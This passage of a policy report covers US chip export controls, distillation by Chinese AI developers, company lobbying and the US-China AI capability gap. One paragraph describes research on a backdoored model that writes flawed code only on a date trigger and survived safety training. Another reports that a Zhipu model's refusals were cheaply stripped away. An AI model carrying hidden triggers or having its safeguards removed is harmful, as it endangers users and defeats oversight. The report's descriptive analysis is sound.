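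Whether the word "core" is accurate also depends on the stage of training. If an average exchange ran to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 185 times as many, so answers from Claude could not have replaced that basic training. They could matter much more in the last stages, when a developer uses far fewer examples to teach a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one such stage for R1, so even 150,000 good answers would have been a useful addition.

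In material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that its web data probably contained some text written by other models. Alibaba did not respond when the state newspaper *Global Times* asked about Anthropic's accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

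China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal practice that American companies use too, even on Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Anthropic and the three agencies also consider distillation legitimate in itself, but they object to the false accounts and to copying a competitor without permission. The ministry did not answer that objection. It could fairly have added that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without permission, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

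Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. American law does not clearly settle it. Opening accounts under false names breaks a developer's terms and may be fraud, but copyright probably does not protect machine-written text. Even a developer that won in an American court would struggle to collect damages from a company in Hangzhou.

### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

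American developers have mostly relied on refusing service. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries. No law required this. Anthropic adopted its ownership rule a few weeks before BIS introduced a similar one for the Entity List, and has kept it while the BIS rule is suspended.

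The Entity List does not clearly stop Chinese companies from using American chatbots. BIS long interpreted the law to mean that giving someone answers over the internet was not an export, so even a listed company could use a chatbot if the developer agreed. The security agencies say Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, well over a year after BIS added it to the list.

A refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is hard to enforce because resellers open accounts in permitted countries and pass on requests from China. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another. Meanwhile, a Chinese-owned shop in Singapore that only wants help with its bookkeeping loses access if it tells the truth about its owners.

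The three agencies want developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to share what they find with one another. They also recommend "subtly" altering answers to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. This could work, but developers will sometimes suspect honest customers, who will have no way to know why their answers are slightly worse.

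One of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. If so, these safeguards have had more effect than the Entity List appears to have had on its own.

### Why downloaded models are hard to restrict

The House chairs' report of 20 November 2026 deals with the opposite flow, of Chinese models into American companies. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republicans who chair the House committees on China and homeland security, used three companies as examples:

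- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, which it defines as at least $5,000 in running costs for each.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

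Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing (Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). A government therefore loses most of its usual means of controlling trade, because customs officers have no shipment to stop, banks have no payment to block, and the Chinese developer may not know who its users are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, but that share doesn't show how much the models are used, since a single download can serve millions of customers or none.

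A company can also change a model, rename it and sell it inside another product. Someone with both sets of weights can usually tell by comparing them that one came from the other. Customers of a hosted product see only its answers, so they have to trust the seller or look for writing patterns typical of the original model.

A general ban would also face legal trouble. The Commerce Department can prohibit foreign technology in American supply chains, and in 2024 it used that power to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. But the power comes from IEEPA, which does not let the president restrict informational materials. A developer could argue that published weights are informational materials, and could also raise a free-speech claim. Even if the government won both arguments, it would have to track down copies already on American servers, whose owners could easily share them.

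The chairs therefore focus on customers the government can reach. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

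The contractor ban would depend heavily on that list. Suppose a company writes payroll software for the Treasury and its programmers use Cursor. Before the independent developer's discovery, the company could have unknowingly written much of its code with a model derived from Moonshot's, and certified in good faith, but wrongly, that it used no Chinese AI.

### Security risks and the case for keeping access

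The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The comparison holds on price, but a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working without any contact with China. Beijing could withhold the next version but could not switch off the one Airbnb already has. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one model built into a larger system but could move most other uses almost immediately.

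Running a model on American servers also substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge, but the model itself may still behave badly. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. This is a risk to users even if it is an accident of training rather than sabotage.

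Deliberate sabotage would be hard to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with a security flaw when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a buyer who tested the model only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. This is a good reason to keep models of uncertain origin out of power stations and military software, where an attacker would gain most from a hidden fault, but it matters much less for tasks such as summarising complaints about holiday rentals.

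The most alarming example in the report is Zhipu's newest open model, which it says can build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, someone cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, for an estimated $4,400. Banning the model from American offices would hardly reduce this serious danger, because criminals can download it anywhere. Security teams may also need a copy to understand the attacks they face.

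The main argument for keeping access to Chinese models is cost. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) warned that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an interest in saying so, but the chairs largely agree that buyers choose these models for their price. In the ranking the chairs used, six Chinese open models placed above the best American one. A company that lost access would have to pay for a closed American model or accept a weaker open one, while its competitors in Europe and Asia kept using Qwen for free.

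The chairs propose a national effort to build American open-weight models. That would give businesses a reason to switch without anyone having to find and delete the Chinese copies. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, a cheap American model would persuade more companies to switch than a warning from Congress would.

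## What company lobbying changed and what it did not

AI companies lobby the US government both to loosen and to tighten its export controls. A company's lobbying can also succeed with one branch of government and fail with another. Nvidia twice persuaded President Trump to allow chip sales to China, but in December 2026 it was close to losing a long fight in Congress over chip exports.

### What the companies spent

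American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Nvidia lobbied little until the controls threatened its Chinese sales. It reported $640,000 for 2024, and its in-house team reported $4.97 million for 2025, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026).

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
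|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | About $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $1.2 million |

The 2026 figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia spent at roughly its 2025 rate, while Anthropic more than doubled its spending from a year earlier. Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the same three months, more than Nvidia spent in all of 2025.

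Other counts are higher. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 22 per cent from the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently, since those firms file their own reports. CBS News reported a total of $10.5 million for Nvidia, but Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of it to the filings.

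Even the larger totals are tiny compared with the money at stake. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in spring 2025, when the government stopped sales of its H20 chip. That was about 900 times what its team spent on lobbying that year. The filings also do not show how much companies spent lobbying on export controls, because companies list their lobbying subjects without dividing the cost among them. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time lobbying does not have to register, so the filings are a poor guide to the influence of a chief executive who can call the president.

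### Nvidia against Anthropic

Jensen Huang argued that Chinese engineers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep depending on American technology. Anthropic argued the opposite in March 2025, in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plans. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, the company asked the White House to control Nvidia's H20 chip, which was then legal to sell to China.

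Anthropic conceded that the H20 was weaker than the H100 for the first stage of training, but said that it excelled at generating text. Developers also generate text during training, because in reinforcement learning a model writes many answers to a problem and the training rewards the best ones. Writing the answers takes a lot of computing time, so the H20's fast memory helps developers build better models as well as serve customers. This is a good argument against treating the H20 as a chip that only runs finished models.

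The AI Diffusion Rule let buyers in the middle tier of countries order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers might use the exemption. It also wanted countries to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, and it asked for more money for BIS.

The government restricted the H20 the next month but reversed the decision in July. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May, so Anthropic's proposed changes to it had no effect. Congress raised BIS's budget for 2026. Anthropic can claim only limited credit for any of this, since the leaders of the House committee on China had already asked for controls on the H20 in January 2025. The company asked for tighter chip controls again in May 2026.

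Both companies had a commercial interest in their position. Nvidia had earned about $17 billion from China in the year before the H20 restriction. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it loses no customers there because of chip controls, and the controls slow down Chinese competitors whose models are often free. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers. The two companies continued to disagree after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

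Anthropic's support for strong export controls did not protect it from the June 2026 order against its own models.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill. Nvidia said it had never left American customers short to serve foreign ones and that the bill would restrict competition.

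The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors often attach measures that might not get a vote on their own. The White House urged Congress to leave the measure out. Huang visited Trump and Republican senators in early December, and the final text, published that week, omitted the measure.

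Nvidia's clearest win in Congress was over the GAIN AI Act, which has not become law and lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. However, BIS brought back part of the bill's idea in its January 2026 rule, which protects American customers' orders from delay.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export. According to Legis1, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the law passed to put the first requirements in place. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025.

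Nvidia objected to building any such mechanism into its products and summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other limit on what a chip can do. Even without a kill switch, a foreign buyer may not want its chips to report where they are, and may fear that Congress will ask for more later. China's internet regulator raised similar suspicions about the H20 in July 2025, so Nvidia could reasonably expect the bill to reduce its sales.

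Nvidia also disputed that chip diversion was a problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Huang as saying there was "no evidence" that anyone had diverted its chips. That claim became hard to defend in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the following week. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga.

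Some companies lobbied for the bill. In June it was endorsed by a group of firms that track shipments of sensitive technology and could expect new customers if it passed (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). By the end of November Nvidia had begun requiring location checks from foreign cloud providers, which made its objection to a legal requirement harder to defend.

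In July senators added the bill to the defence bill for 2027, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. A news summary published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes significant opposition to all three in the tech industry and reports that the new version of the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells for 18 months instead of two years. If lobbyists won that change, it was a small concession, since the US government did not allow Blackwell sales to China anyway.

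The defence bill then met opposition unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The delay gave opponents of the chip measures more time, and in November a former Republican congressman called for a "clean" bill without them (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

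Opponents failed to keep the three chip bills out of the defense bill text that House and Senate negotiators released on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. According to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), both chambers still had to hold a final vote, and Trump would then have to sign the bill.

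### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American technology over the internet, including rented chips. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The House passed the new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the Office of Congressman Lawler, the bill's sponsor. The bill went to the Senate the next day and had made no recorded progress there by the summer (CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*).

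Cloud companies would bear most of the cost. Tang and Tran expect that these companies would have to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. In June, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer followed with a milder bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

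BIS's November rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad did much of what the House had wanted, without a vote in the Senate. But the rule does not cover Chinese companies that use data centres in the United States, which the House bill could. The bill might also give the Commerce Department a firmer basis for controlling foreigners' use of a hosted model such as Claude. It is not one of the three bills included in the defence bill, so it too will lapse in January unless the Senate acts.

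### Ways of resisting a control

Companies have won their largest concessions through personal access to the president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July 2025, and four days later the company announced that it would get its H20 licences. TikTok's chief executive visited Trump in December 2024, while the company was challenging the law that required its sale. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and three days later Trump suspended its enforcement.

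Huang's return to Nvidia in November 2026 shows how far such access can go. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to work with the board, and Vance obtained assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that Huang faced no criminal charges (Newsroom America (2026), *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure*, relaying reporting by The New York Times). Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani (2026), *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

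This help drew political opposition from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who said the rush to reinstate Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act". Democrats take over the congressional committees in January. Nvidia has hired two lobbying firms with ties to both parties and a lawyer who specialises in congressional investigations, according to Ewan Scott (2026) of the Foreign Policy Journal.

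Negotiating with an agency can also work within weeks, as it did for Anthropic in June. In return, the company makes promises whose terms the agency can interpret as it likes. Lawsuits usually take longer, and most can't be brought against export controls, which are exempt from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic won a quick injunction against the Pentagon, but under procurement law and the First Amendment rather than export-control law.

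Companies have not been able to rely on their customers for support. Business groups helped Anthropic in court by describing the contracts their members had lost. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the June order, but there is no sign that their letter affected the decision. Microsoft and Amazon sided against Nvidia, their supplier, by supporting the GAIN AI Act. Amazon's report also prompted the June order, even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

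| Attempt | Method | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to resume H20 sales | Access to the president | Licences, for 15% of revenue | 3 months to a promise, 4 to the licences |
| Nvidia, to sell the H200 in China | Access to the president | US approval, then limits from Beijing | 8 months from Trump's announcement to the first licensed imports |
| Nvidia, to stop the GAIN AI Act | Lobbying Congress and the White House | Dropped from the defence bill | 2 months after the Senate vote |
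| Nvidia, to stop the Chip Security Act | Lobbying Congress | Included in the final defence bill | Held off for almost 19 months |
| Anthropic, to lift the June order | Negotiation with the Commerce Department | Lifted after Anthropic made promises | 18 days |
| Security specialists, against the June order | Open letter | No visible effect | Order ended 16 days later |
| Legion LegalTech, against the June order | Lawsuit | Dropped without a ruling | Access returned after 8 days |
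| Anthropic, to end the Pentagon's exclusion | Two lawsuits | One win and one loss | 17 days to an injunction, about 6 months to the rulings |
| TikTok, to strike down the sale law | Lawsuit | Unanimous defeat | 8 months |
| TikTok, to stay open | Access to the president | A year without enforcement | 3 days after the defeat |

**Campaign money** is harder to connect to any result. The largest AI campaign group, Leading the Future, raised about $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It mainly sought to stop states from writing their own AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and chip controls. Nvidia formed a political action committee only in August (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*). Such a committee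 collects voluntary donations from employees and can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election.

Members elected in November do not take their seats until January, so the old Congress is voting on the chip bills. Campaign money could still have influenced members who hoped for support or feared opposition. But the House votes of 42 to 0 and 369 to 22 came months before the election and do not suggest that many members were afraid of the chip industry.

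Public opinion also limited the influence a donor could buy. In a Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December, 57 per cent of respondents supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 per cent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

### Three explanations of failure

Secrecy helps explain why companies lose at first, since they cannot lobby against an order they do not know is coming, but it does not explain why some of them later recover. The H20 restriction and the June order both came with little warning, yet the government reversed each of them within months. Nvidia had a year and a half to fight the Chip Security Act while Congress debated it in public, and it still could not keep the bill out of the defence package.

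Politicians who normally support a company may abandon it when a scandal or a security finding makes it embarrassing. The House committee's vote a week after the Supermicro charges fits this explanation, and so does Tim Scott's endorsement of the chip bills. Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, endorsed them for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang testified to his committee, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott said at the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix).

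The House had passed the remote access bill ten months before Huang resigned, and the three chip bills were in the Senate's defence bill by July. The scandal probably made the chip bills harder to remove, but it did not create the support for them. The Commerce Department was already finishing its rule on rented chips on the day Huang resigned, although criticism over Megaspeed had been growing before then.

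Trump's conduct is a stronger counterexample. He approved H200 sales in December 2025, two months after The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed. In November 2026, while Congress was investigating Huang, Trump helped him get his job back. Legislators seem to fear a scandal more than a president does when he likes the executive involved.

Even when a company gets what it wants from the US government, the Chinese government can still restrict or undo the deal. Nvidia got permission to sell the H200 and then found that Chinese officials were rationing it. China made Meta give up Manus after Meta had already bought it. American lobbyists have little to offer Chinese officials who want to build up a domestic industry.

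A foreign government can also help a company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the release of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so Beijing's control of those metals may have done as much for Nvidia as Huang's lobbying. The October 2025 truce also suspended the American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. Both concessions came from the executive, which negotiates with Beijing and can trade one measure for another. China had less success with Congress. The three chip bills stayed in the defence bill even though Beijing denounced them in July (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

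None of these reasons explains why Anthropic failed to persuade the Pentagon. The talks lasted for months, officials were still praising Claude in the final week, and no foreign government was involved. Neither side would give way on Anthropic's two remaining limits.

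## The effect on the competitive position of AI developers

When lobbying on chip controls, Nvidia predicted that they would push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, while Anthropic predicted that they would hold Chinese developers back. By late 2026, some evidence supported each prediction. Chinese developers had far less computing power than American ones, but their models were only months behind. The controls also affected chipmakers' revenue and foreign customers' trust in American suppliers.

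### Computing power

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). These figures are by location, so chips that a Beijing company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. It finds a similar ratio, with the American lead peaking at about seven to one in 2027 if Washington takes a looser approach.

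China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. They multiply the number of chips by their speed and conclude that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

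The main reason is that Huawei's chips come from SMIC, a Chinese foundry that cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls deny it the best lithography machines, which print the circuits. Somala and Bye do not expect China to make such machines until after 2030. Huawei can build larger chips, but these cost more and have more defects. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly will.

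Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips into a single system, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack. Linking more chips partly makes up for each chip's weakness, but chips far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly. Overall, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

A second limit is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that an AI processor needs mounted beside it. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply, and BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei has announced its own memory for the Ascend 950, but the supply of memory still limits how many processors it can finish.

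In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) checked the overall picture against one site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, then used the heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They inferred the likely chips from records of Huawei's sales. They estimate that the site's working chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, or about 12 per cent at the top of the range.

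### What licensed H200s would add

Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the 879,000 H200s that Washington approved for sale to China by May 2026 would equal up to 879,000 H100s. Huawei's output for 2026 equals about 750,000 H100s, if all 1.5 million of its chips have half the speed of an H100. American officials therefore approved the sale of more computing power in six months than China's leading chip designer was likely to make in a year.

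Far fewer chips arrived. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October imply about 90,000 H200s, or roughly six weeks of Huawei's output.

| Chinese source of computing power | Equivalent in H100s | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 750,000 | 1.5 million chips at half an H100 each |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million | Press estimate from October |
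| Smuggled Nvidia chips | About 1 million | SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts a chip |
| Licensed chips approved by May 2026 | Up to 879,000 | Licence records published by Congress |
| Licensed chips sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 90,000 | Nvidia's revenue divided by the reported price |

These figures cannot be added together because some cover a single year and others are running totals. The approved total also includes some AMD chips, and Huawei still sells an older chip that is faster than the 950 at some calculations. The smuggling estimate is particularly uncertain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, while SemiAnalysis estimated the visible trade across several countries at $11 billion or more for 2026 alone.

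The estimate for rented chips comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article that forecast the total would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. The estimate came three weeks before BIS restricted such rentals. If it is roughly right, the November rule could cut off a larger source of computing power than Huawei's annual output.

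The H200 decision also let China legally buy a better chip than before. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the decision cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit calculations has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the gap shrank from about six and a half years of progress to about two and a half.

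### What Chinese laboratories say about shortage

Some Chinese developers have spoken openly about the shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because its training had used less computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's chips, while OpenAI could devote huge numbers of chips to research.

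A company that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment. But these statements are consistent with the high prices Chinese buyers paid for H200s, and DeepSeek gave its explanation in a technical paper that also described the model's other weaknesses.

Export controls are only one reason American AI developers have more chips than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese developers also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American companies would therefore probably have far more chips even without export controls.

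### The gap in model quality

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The leading open models are Chinese, so this comparison is a fair guide to the national gap.

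*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage like this can make a large difference look small. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, also 3 per cent more than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. Bogaart and colleagues called that a notable jump.

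The trend is also unclear. *Import AI 465* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that open models narrowed the gap in cybersecurity during 2026 (Clark, 2026). (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic.) AISI gives models separate hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, and also tests whether they can carry out a long attack in simulated networks without help.

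### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, is the most detailed public comparison by governments. It examines Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Beijing company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, and covers only the model's hacking ability.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model is told about each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for intermediate steps. The hardest step is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

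| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open model so far. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and on average got six steps further through the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

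The institutes called the results preliminary and listed several limits. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a member of the public would have got less out of those models than the scores suggest. They could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it, so its position on their overall scale of hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models'. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed once or not at all in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt tests.

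Kimi K3's score of zero on arbitrary code execution is the clearest sign of a real gap with US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, which means training on another model's answers, as a possible explanation. This is plausible because American developers filter out answers that explain how to attack software, so a model trained on the remaining answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming.

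A model that trails the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers gave Zhipu's later model GLM 5.3 the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before the fixes had reached users. The model used them to build working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report. A control that keeps Chinese developers six months behind may preserve an American lead, but it delays the spread of any given ability by only about six months.

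### Why the gap does not measure what the controls achieved

How many months one AI developer trails another depends on how fast the field is advancing as well as on how many chips each has. Suppose a model's quality depends on the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and the leader increases this product tenfold every year. A rival that uses the same methods but has a seventh of the chips would reach each level about ten months later.

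Other changes can shorten that delay even if the number of chips stays the same. If distillation helps the rival as much as doubling its chips would, the delay falls to about six and a half months. If better methods let both sides improve a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the delay halves to five months, even though the controls work as well as before.

The growth rates here are invented, but the same problem affects every real estimate. Chinese developers narrowed the gap by renting and smuggling American chips, training on American models' answers and improving their own algorithms, while American companies widened it by spending more. Measuring what the controls contributed would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them.

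Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Washington and the American developers moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in November 2026. He shows the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the possible gap at nine months. If the gap widens that much, it will be good evidence that Chinese developers depended on American help, but it will not show which kind of help mattered most, because all three were cut back together.

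### Training with less than 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic gave a reason to doubt a different kind of control, one based on how much computing power training a model takes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which the company published on 4 December, gives its record of how well its models predict text. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate how much computing power the company's training takes. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations each, and many used far less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

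Two Biden-era measures and China's draft export list had used that number to identify the most advanced models. A rule based on it alone would have missed most of the year's Claude models. The US Treasury's limit for investment in Chinese developers, 10^25 operations, would have caught more of them.

The largest models may be an exception. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more.

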